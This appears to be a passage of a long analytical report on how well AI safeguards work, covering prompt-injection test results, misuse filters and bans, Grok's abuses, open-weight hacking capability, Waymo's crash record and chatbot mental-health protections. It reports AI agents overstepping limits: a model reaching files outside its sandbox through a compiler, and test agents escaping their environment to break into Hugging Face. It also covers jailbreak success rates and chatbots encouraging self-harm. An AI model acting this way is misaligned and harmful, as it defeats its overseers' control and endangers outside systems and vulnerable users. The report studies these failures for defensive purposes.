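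Another safeguard, a filter against misuse, turned out to make Fable 5.1 more vulnerable to prompt injection. When the filter flags a request as possibly helping someone carry out a cyberattack, it passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack went through Opus 4.8. None succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the filter may have diverted the most aggressive attacks, and Fable 5.1 might not have resisted all of those.

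Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it included. It also warned that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Other developers have disclosed less. VentureBeat compared system cards from around the start of 2026 and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 did not give attack success rates for different kinds of agent or for repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 gave improvements relative to earlier models but no rates. Customers need to know how often a single attempt succeeds to use the formula for repeated attempts.

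### Limiting the damage

Since some attacks will get through, developers and companies also try to limit what an intruder can do. In Srivastava and Sah's formula for expected loss, keeping attackers out reduces the chance of a failure, while limiting the damage reduces the other two terms, the chance that a failure leads to harm and the average severity of that harm.

The most dependable defence is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. Anthropic observes that an agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. An agent that can summarise email but not send it can't forward a month of messages, however persuasive the hidden instruction is, though it could still give the user a false summary. The limit works even if nobody recognises the attack, so repeated attempts won't get around it. It is less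 convenient, because the user has to send every reply.

When an agent needs to act, a second program can check each action before it takes effect. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines probes that inspect incoming text with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. The company points out that an attack has to defeat both. The two layers are less likely to miss the same attacks than two text filters would be, because they examine different things.

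The browser test is the best evidence for this combination. With auto mode on, successful attempts against Fable 5.1 fell from 29 out of 1,100 to zero. But the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from blocking actions and how much from the probes. It also used attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against auto mode itself. Even if the attacks had been developed against auto mode, zero successes in 110 scenarios would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence.

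Companies can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps it away from other files and systems. This contains the damage only if the isolation holds. In one of thousands of trials by an outside tester, Fable 5.1 used a compiler, a program that translates code, to retrieve files from outside its sandbox. The tester had given it access to the compiler.

Outside the laboratories, many companies have yet to take basic steps to limit damage. Only 37% of the breached organisations in IBM's study said they encrypt sensitive data both in storage and in transit, which would make stolen files much harder to read. Fewer than half actively secure the accounts that belong to software rather than people. AI agents use these accounts, often with broad permissions, so an attacker who takes over an agent may gain access to far more than its task requires.

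Organisations are also slow to identify and contain breaches. Security Management reports that those in the study took an average of 247 days. The average breach cost $4.99 million, and organisations that used AI and automation in their security work saved an average of $1.93 million per breach.

Sampling only breached organisations is appropriate here because the question is what happens after an attacker gets in. However, the saving still comes from comparing different companies. Those that can afford automated security probably also have more staff and better backups, which would also reduce the cost of a breach.

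## Do safeguards stop people from using AI to cause harm?

People who misuse AI seldom need to break into a system, because most services accept anyone who signs up. Safeguards can sharply reduce the harm done through a particular service, especially by people who wouldn't try hard to get around them. The effect on total harm is less certain, because determined offenders can switch to models that no company controls.

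### The layers a misuser meets

A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests will probably decline if someone asks it to write malicious software. If it complies, a filter may catch the request or the answer. The company may also notice a user who keeps rephrasing the request. It can then close the account and check the identity of anyone who opens a new one. Some developers also offer their most capable models only to approved organisations, or remove hacking material from the training data so the model learns less about hacking.

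| Layer | What it can prevent | How to measure its effect | If anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Help for people who ask openly | Send the model the same harmful and harmless requests before and after the training | Users can often reverse it |
| Filters | Harmful requests and answers that get past the model's training | Have people check random samples of what the filter blocks and lets through | Users can leave them out |
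| Account checks and bans | Repeated attempts by the same person | Count how many banned users return and how soon the company catches them | There are no accounts to ban |
| Restricted access | Use by anyone the developer hasn't approved | Compare attacks before and after the developer widens access | It has no effect |
| Removing training material | Skills the model would have learned from it | Train one version with the material and one without, and set both the same tasks | It lasts until someone trains the model further |

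A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, permanently loses most of its ways to prevent misuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that the developer can't monitor or filter what people do with the model on their own computers, or ban them from using it.

A test of refusals or filters should include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would prevent all misuse but be useless. It should also include disguised harmful requests, since Stanford HAI found that every model tested became less safe under jailbreak attempts. Account bans help by limiting how many times someone can try, so a trick that works once in 100 attempts is of little use to someone who is banned after five.

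### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users in public on the social network X, so outsiders can see what happens when its safeguards change. In July 2025 it began to praise Hitler and repeat antisemitic tropes. Information Age's *xAI's Grok bot goes on anti-Semitic tirade* links the posts to a new instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI blamed an update that went live late on 7 July and brought back old instructions. It ran for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

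Grok's replies attributed the change to looser "woke filters", but a chatbot's output is poor evidence about its design. The other two accounts concern the written instructions that steer the model rather than a separate filter. Such instructions are easy to change, and Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", so users also played a part.

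Nobody seems to have measured how much the instructions affected Grok's replies. eWeek gives one example from before the update, when Grok described a slur against disabled people as largely unacceptable in mainstream settings. Measuring the effect would require comparing the share of hateful replies before, during and after the 16 hours.

Old posts can't fully supply those figures because xAI deleted some of the worst ones. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of Grok's conversations on X, has the same problem and describes its measured rate of toxic replies as a lower bound. If moderators removed more posts from the bad period than from other weeks, the surviving posts would make the update look less harmful than it was.

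It is just as hard to credit one safeguard with stopping Grok's antisemitic posts. xAI paused Grok's replies, removed the old instructions and said in a statement quoted by CBS News that it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts. Any of these steps could have stopped the posts.

### The sexualised images of early 2026

On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and many X users began asking the chatbot to undress women and children in photographs. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before, according to The New York Times (2026). Both totals include harmless images.

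Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok generated differ. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a researcher's count of about 6,700 an hour over one day in early January. Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* gives a total of 3 million over 11 days, or about 11,400 an hour. Around 23,000 of those 3 million images appeared to depict children.

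xAI first restricted the feature on 9 January, when it limited image generation on X to paying users. The separate Grok app stayed free, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer undress images of real people, Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports.

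*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that about half of 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women. On 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%.

The measures announced on 14 January can hardly explain this fall, because AI Forensics measured it on 13 and 14 January. The subscription requirement may have contributed, but it would lower the share, and not just the number, only if paying users asked for different pictures than other users did. A filter that xAI hadn't yet announced seems a more likely cause, and AI Forensics infers that X had installed some safeguards.

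The restrictions probably caused much of the fall on X, although a craze can also fade within two weeks. Grok's website and app could still produce full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January, and an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews (2026). Not all of this was abuse, because Grok's "spicy mode" allowed adult content, but it suggests that demand hadn't disappeared.

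Even if the share falls sharply, there can still be many victims. If Grok had kept producing images at the rate of early January, 10% of them would have been about 49,000 images a day, more than its total daily output before the craze. The true number was probably much lower, since the subscription requirement must have reduced the volume. The restrictions also had gaps. Reuters reports that X blocked sexualised images in public posts but applied further limits only in unspecified places where such content is illegal.

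Other companies' tools offer a rough comparison. ChatGPT filters unsafe requests before it makes an image, and Google's Nano Banana prohibits sexually explicit content. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* reports that both have been "far less visibly abused at scale" and concludes that even basic safeguards can work. Abuse of these tools may be harder to see, because Grok posted its pictures publicly, while an image made in a private chat leaves no public trace unless someone shares it. Still, the difference supports the idea that Grok's missing safeguards mattered, because people who wanted such pictures could have tried the other tools too.

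### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried to build a safeguard into an open-weight model before giving up control of it. The company had noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage of training. The company removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

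Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had kept the material. Each had three attempts at every task in a test that involved writing working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, and the version with the material solved 90.5%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

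The comparison isolates the effect of removing explicit hacking lessons unusually well. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it prevented only about a sixth of the score increase over K3 that would otherwise have occurred (9.5 of 57.2 points). A model that understands code well enough to repair it can also find flaws to exploit, so much of the hacking skill remains without those lessons.

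Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). By Moonshot's count, an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so K3.1 Pro added nothing new on this test.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, on longer attacks against simulated company networks. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on one small network in three of ten attempts, against two of ten for Mythos 5. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so the testers didn't need a jailbreak. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two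 models, and the networks had no human defenders, but the removal clearly did not make K3.1 Pro weak at hacking.

### Restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave trusted defenders access so that they could repair their software first. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

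The head start was short because in August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Fasano and colleagues say can also build complete attacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in this comparison. However, an American government centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

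Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking by six to seven months. If that gap applied when GLM-5.3 was released, the model matched the best closed models of January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. It can therefore share the ability that worried Anthropic without being as good as Mythos Preview. AISI put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and its December tests suggest that the gap has stayed about the same since.

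AISI treats the gap between restricted and open models as time to prepare, and a few months are valuable if defenders use them. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models has made the dispute over who should have access to Mythos moot, but that would be true only if restricted access had to stop attackers permanently.

The value of Glasswing's discoveries depends on how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities companies repaired, and how many users installed the repairs, before August. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) shows that publishing a repair can help attackers for a while. GLM-5.3 used published fixes to work out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. A good measure of Glasswing would be the share of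 these vulnerabilities that had been repaired on users' computers by the time a comparable open model appeared.

### Where do blocked users go?

A safeguard prevents less harm than it blocks if some offenders get the same help elsewhere:

harm prevented overall = harm blocked × (1 − share displaced)

If a filter blocks 1,000 fake images and users make 300 of them with another tool, the filter has prevented 700. The share that users make elsewhere depends on how much they want the images and how good the other tools are.

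The Grok craze probably drew in many people who would not have searched for a specialist undressing app. Such apps already existed, but output rose 14-fold only when users could request a picture in a public reply. Many of these users would presumably stop if their requests failed. Those who moved to Grok's own app could still make the images, but Grok no longer posted them under the victim's photograph. This reduces the public humiliation but doesn't undo the abuse.

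A small group may account for much of the abuse. The Centre for Information Resilience found that prolific posters produced a substantial share of it on 7 January. Suppose 90 casual users make five images each and ten persistent users make 55 each. If one tool adds a filter and only the persistent users move to another tool, 55% of the images still appear even though 90% of users have stopped. To find the real share of images that still appear, researchers would need to follow the same people across services, or count new images on all the main sites before and after one of them adds a filter.

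There is more reason to expect displacement with deepfake fraud, because fraudsters work for money, often in organised groups, and can run voice-cloning programs on their own computers without an account that a company could close. The organisers of the Taipei romance scam had been working since 2022, before ChatGPT spread. This shows that a gang could operate without the newest chatbots, but not that safeguards had driven it to other tools. Displacement would be easier to test if a large voice-cloning service introduced identity checks in one country first. If fraud losses involving cloned voices fell there but not in similar countries, the checks would probably have prevented fraud rather than moved it to another service.

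For hacking, the open-weight alternatives are good and often cheaper. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. AISI calculated that tasks both models always solved cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model with similar hacking skills. A criminal whom Anthropic bans therefore loses little, unless the attack requires something only the latest closed models can do. These figures show that switching is easy, but they don't measure how many banned users have switched.

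### What a count of banned accounts measures

Companies also publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse, as OpenAI did in October 2026. Each ban is evidence that someone misused the service and that the company noticed. The total therefore depends on both:

banned accounts = abusive accounts × share detected

A rise in the number of accounts banned for abuse can't alone show whether misuse grew or enforcement improved. Suppose a company has 10,000 abusive accounts and detects 10% of them, so it bans 1,000. The next year, abuse falls to 8,000 accounts, but better monitoring detects 20% of them, so bans rise to 1,600 even though misuse has declined.

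A ban can come before or after the harm, so reports would be more useful if they showed how long after the first abusive request each ban came and how many banned people returned under other names.

Companies can estimate the accounts they miss by borrowing a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose one monitoring system finds 500 abusive accounts, a second finds 400, and 200 appear on both lists. The first system found half of those that the second found. If it finds the same share of all abusive accounts, there are about 1,000:

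500 × 400 / 200 = 1,000

The two systems together found 700 of an estimated 1,000 accounts, leaving about 300 undetected. This estimate assumes that the systems work independently, but users careful enough to fool one will often fool the other, so the number undetected is likely to be higher. Even a rough estimate, repeated every year with the same systems, would track the trend in misuse better than the number of bans does.

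### How much harm does AI add?

A criminal who used AI might have done some or all of the same damage without it. The harm added by AI is the difference between the damage done and the damage the criminal would have done anyway. Suppose a fraud gang used to talk to 200 people a day and deceive one in 100, or two people. With AI, it talks to 1,000 people a day and deceives one in 200, or five people. The gang used AI to deceive all five, but the added harm is three more victims a day.

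The available figures don't allow this calculation for fraud. In the FBI figures that Mengesha and colleagues used, about 6% of investment fraud complaints in 2025 had a link to AI. That share probably understates AI's involvement, because victims may not recognise a fake voice or a machine-written message. But it could overstate the harm AI added, since some of the victims would have been deceived without AI.

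AI probably added much more to the abuse on X, because convincingly undressing a stranger in a photo once took skill and time, and with Grok it took only a one-sentence prompt. Anyone can write posts like Grok's antisemitic ones of July 2025 without help, but Grok gave them a large audience and the apparent authority of an official account.

AI can replace scarce hacking expertise. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete one of its simulated 32-step attacks. K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on a different simulated network cost about $42 each. At that price, AI could greatly increase the harm done by people who lack hacking skills and can't afford to hire experts. It could add less to the harm done by a government that already employs experts. Researchers could test this by giving volunteers the same hacking tasks in a simulated network and letting a random half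 use an AI model.

Such a trial would measure the skill that AI adds rather than the harm, because real attackers also have to evade defenders and turn stolen access into money. Defenders use the same models, and each flaw they repair in time prevents attacks. An estimate of the harm AI adds to hacking would have to subtract these prevented attacks, which leave no record.

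## Do safety measures protect chatbot users and people on the road?

Driverless cars and chatbots can harm people in ordinary use, without an attack or misuse. There is good evidence that one company's driverless cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, although the cars keep failing in new ways. Chatbot companies have added many safeguards since 2025, but the public evidence doesn't show how much harm the safeguards prevent.

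### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. That is about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023, and three serious crashes instead of 58.

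Waymo builds the comparison in five steps:

1. It counts its own crashes from the reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. It includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.
2. It works out a human crash rate from police records and official mileage estimates for the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police.
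4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes per mile.
5. It counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers puts two vehicles in the human total, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver puts only one in Waymo's.

Human drivers nationally have 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because one crash can involve several vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate of crashed vehicles with the human rate of crashes would make its cars look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

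The third and fourth steps matter more because both raise the estimated human crash rate, which makes Waymo look safer by comparison. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The effect of weighting by area is harder to remove, but in San Francisco it contributes to a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the rate in Phoenix.

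Outside researchers have compared driverless and human crashes by removing minor crashes from the driverless total instead of adding unreported ones to the human total. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, including doubtful cases.

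Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The judgements were subjective, but the two methods have different weaknesses and still give nearly the same figure for injuries.

Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two Waymo crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers across the whole urban area around San Francisco had only 1.27 reported injury crashes per million miles. Adjusting for unreported crashes raises that to about 1.9. This much less favourable comparison would reduce Waymo's advantage in the city, where its own rate is 0.67, from 90% to 64%.

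Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues used were empty, which also complicates the results because there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that crashes that set off an airbag, which can happen without passengers, also fell by 82%. That is a good answer, although a taxi driving empty between fares also adds traffic that a private car wouldn't.

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead at a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Their rate of being hit from behind, which a cautious car has less control over, was only 40% lower, and that difference could be chance.

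Neither study provides much evidence about deaths. In the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars had been in three over that distance, the difference could easily be due to chance. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to judge, and it leaves out freeways for the same reason.

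The human drivers in the comparison also include people who are drunk or looking at their phones. This is the right standard for deciding whether replacing human drivers would reduce injuries. But it doesn't show that the cars are as safe as they could be, and cars that are safe on average can still fail in many individual cases.

### The freeway ban and the recalls

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no vehicles collided at the construction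 site. It then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

Waymo had already tried to stop its cars from entering freeway construction zones and driving through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the cars either failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, a summary of the recall, says that Waymo began updating the software of 3,871 vehicles on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Less than five months later, the regulator concluded that the corrective measures hadn't stopped the cars from entering the zones.

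Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, something then blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that 4,488 vehicles were recalled, the whole driverless fleet.

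School buses have also been a persistent problem. American drivers must stop for a bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymos that stopped correctly but then drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop sign. All the affected cars received new software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed, because most of the known violations came after it.

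That count alone doesn't show whether violations became rarer, since it also depends on how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update. But the update didn't eliminate the fault, and even if violations did become rarer, each one could still endanger a child stepping into the road.

This is consistent with the crash figures. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone does not add to the injury-crash count, even if it came close. The published comparison also excludes freeways. It pools years of driving under many software versions, so a fault introduced by one update might hardly change the total.

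Such faults differ from human mistakes because the cars share software. One person who misreads a construction zone doesn't make the next driver misread it, but three Waymos entered the same closure. Shared software also lets the company correct every car within days, if the correction works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another fault of this kind, in which the cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

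The freeway ban is a blunter safeguard than a software fix because it keeps driverless cars away from freeway hazards, and it is easy to verify. Before those cars can return to freeways, Waymo has to prove that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. Until then, it can test them on freeways with a trained specialist on board.

### When the driver is the safeguard

Most automated driving systems that people can buy still need a driver. Partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. The main protection against software mistakes is therefore the driver's attention, but the software gives the driver less reason to stay attentive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points to the monotony of supervising and to drivers who trust the technology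 too much.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the road safety regulator, NHTSA, concluded that Autopilot didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent out a software update with more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver. When NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot seemed to have played a part.

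NHTSA immediately opened a second inquiry to determine whether the remedy was adequate. Tesla had reported 20 more crashes in cars that had received the update. The agency also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, which makes it a weaker safeguard against inattention.

The twenty crashes after the update show that it didn't prevent all of them, but not whether it helped. To find out, the regulator would need to know how many miles people drove with Autopilot on, before and after the update, on similar roads. Tesla publishes its own figures for miles driven per crash, but comparing them with figures for all American driving makes Autopilot look safer than it is, because drivers use it mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway.

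In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, which analyses insurance claims, reported no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. They had compared BMW and Nissan cars with different equipment. Cars with partial automation usually also have automatic emergency braking, which does prevent crashes, so a lower crash rate doesn't by itself show that partial automation helps. It is also hard to know whether a driver was using the system when a crash happened.

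Earlier that year, IIHS had rated how well 14 such systems made sure drivers were watching the road. It rated 11 of them "poor" and only one "acceptable", the second-best of its four grades. The ratings show that manufacturers were relying on human supervision without doing much to ensure it, though they don't measure crashes.

### What chatbot companies have added

Chatbots never had to pass a test comparable to the one for a driving licence. Mengesha and colleagues note that, as of May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder, yet people use general-purpose chatbots as health tools by default. After several deaths and lawsuits, companies introduced three main kinds of safeguards.

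In September 2025 OpenAI began routing sensitive conversations, such as those in which a user seems to be in danger, from ChatGPT's usual model to one that reasons before it answers. The company considers this model more reliable at following its safety guidelines. Chatbots also show crisis line numbers. Routing can help only if the system detects the danger, and people in distress often hint at it instead of stating it.

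Age checks are meant to identify children who haven't given their real age. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour, such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they are active, and applies stricter rules to accounts that seem to belong to minors. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went further in November 2025 and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations.

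Any system that estimates age will mistake some teenagers for adults and some adults for teenagers. Suppose 10% of users are teenagers, and the system catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. Among 1,000 users, it would restrict 90 teenagers and 45 adults, and 10 teenagers would keep the adult version. A company can catch more of those 10 only by restricting more adults, who then have to prove their age.

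The parental controls that OpenAI added in September 2025 let a parent link an account to a teenager's, set quiet hours and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. An alert requires both a linked account and a detected crisis. In a hypothetical case where parents have linked one teenage account in ten and the system detects 80% of crises, it can alert parents in only 8% of cases, so uptake can matter more than the quality of the detector. Even linking accounts may not be enough. Chakarian reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT's safeguards had failed to alert parents.

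### Tests of short and long conversations

Chatbots' answers to single questions are the easiest to test. In a study published in August 2025, Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians graded how risky a direct answer to each question would be. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the highest-risk questions, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on intermediate-risk ones. The study came before most of the new safeguards, so it is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of how well they work.

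Later that year, the child-safety group Common Sense Media and a psychiatry laboratory at Stanford tested chatbots in longer conversations by posing as teenagers. The chatbots often responded properly to explicit statements of suicidal intent but did much worse when the warning signs emerged gradually. Common Sense Media advised teenagers not to use chatbots for mental health support. Such tests show that a failure is possible and roughly what triggers it, but not how often it happens to real users.

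OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations. This is partly because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, which after several hundred messages includes many of its own sympathetic and agreeable answers. A request that it would have refused at the beginning may then look like a natural continuation. A filter that examines one message at a time can also miss a change over several days.

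Longer conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards didn't weaken, because each reply, like each repeated attack, is another chance for something to go badly wrong. Companies could limit the damage by ending long conversations or restarting them without the earlier messages, either of which could reduce the drift. But abruptly cutting off a suicidal person is also risky, and it isn't obvious which policy is safer.

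### What families and states allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him over months of conversation and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

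OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. It told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use, which required parental consent for minors and prohibited bypassing its safety measures. The two accounts of the safeguards can both be true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give a dangerous answer afterwards. The number of referrals therefore doesn't measure how well a chatbot protects its users.

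In an earlier case against Character.AI, the mother of a 14-year-old in Florida alleged that he had become dependent on one of the company's characters. She also sued Google, and both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. A settlement means that no court decides whether the safeguards were adequate.

Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

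Lawsuits can force companies to disclose records that researchers would not otherwise see. But they are a poor guide to how often chatbot users come to harm, because families sue over the worst outcomes, and someone whom a chatbot persuaded to call for help has no reason to sue.

### What the road data have that chatbot data lack

| | Driverless cars | Partial automation | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
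| Exposure | Waymo publishes its miles, but no national rule requires it | No complete public record of miles with the system on | Companies publish total users and occasional estimates of risky conversations |
| Reports of harm | Compulsory for crashes | Compulsory for serious crashes | Mostly news stories, lawsuits and company statements |
| Comparison group | Human drivers on similar streets | Similar cars without the system | None agreed |

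The first row shows why almost everything known about driverless safety concerns one company, Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes serious enough for their study, and 41 by Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors. Without comparable mileage figures, they couldn't calculate whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

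Crash reports are compulsory, and a crash leaves damaged vehicles, witnesses and often a police file. A harmful chatbot conversation may leave only a record on a company's servers and on the phone of someone who has died. The few laws that require AI developers to report incidents are mostly too narrow to cover such a death. Mengesha and colleagues class vehicle crash filings as direct measurement, their highest grade of evidence. They place their estimate of harmful self-harm conversations one grade lower because they had to combine several partial sources to produce it.

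The comparison group is the hardest part to copy for chatbots. Waymo can be compared with human drivers on the same streets, but the alternative to a chatbot might be a friend, a search engine, a crisis line or nobody. People who confide in a chatbot may also have been at higher risk beforehand, so if they die more often than others their age, the chatbot may not be the cause.

A company could get around this by introducing a safeguard at different times in different places. Suppose OpenAI had switched on parental alerts in half of the American states six months before the rest. Researchers could then have compared changes in hospital admissions for self-harm among teenagers in the two groups. Hospitals record these admissions whether or not anyone suspects a chatbot, and the totals would reflect both the teenagers the alerts helped and those they didn't. If few parents had linked an account,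 the effect might be too small to detect, but the company would at least know that it had to raise uptake first.

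## Why have AI agents acted without permission despite testing and monitoring?

An AI agent can run code, delete files and use other people's accounts, and it may do so without permission even when its developer and its user mean well. In the best-documented cases, agents had more access than they needed, their training had rewarded them for reaching a goal, and the people in charge missed warnings or didn't act on them.

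### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. Agents taking the test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Most of the agents ran on an unusually persistent model that OpenAI never meant to release.

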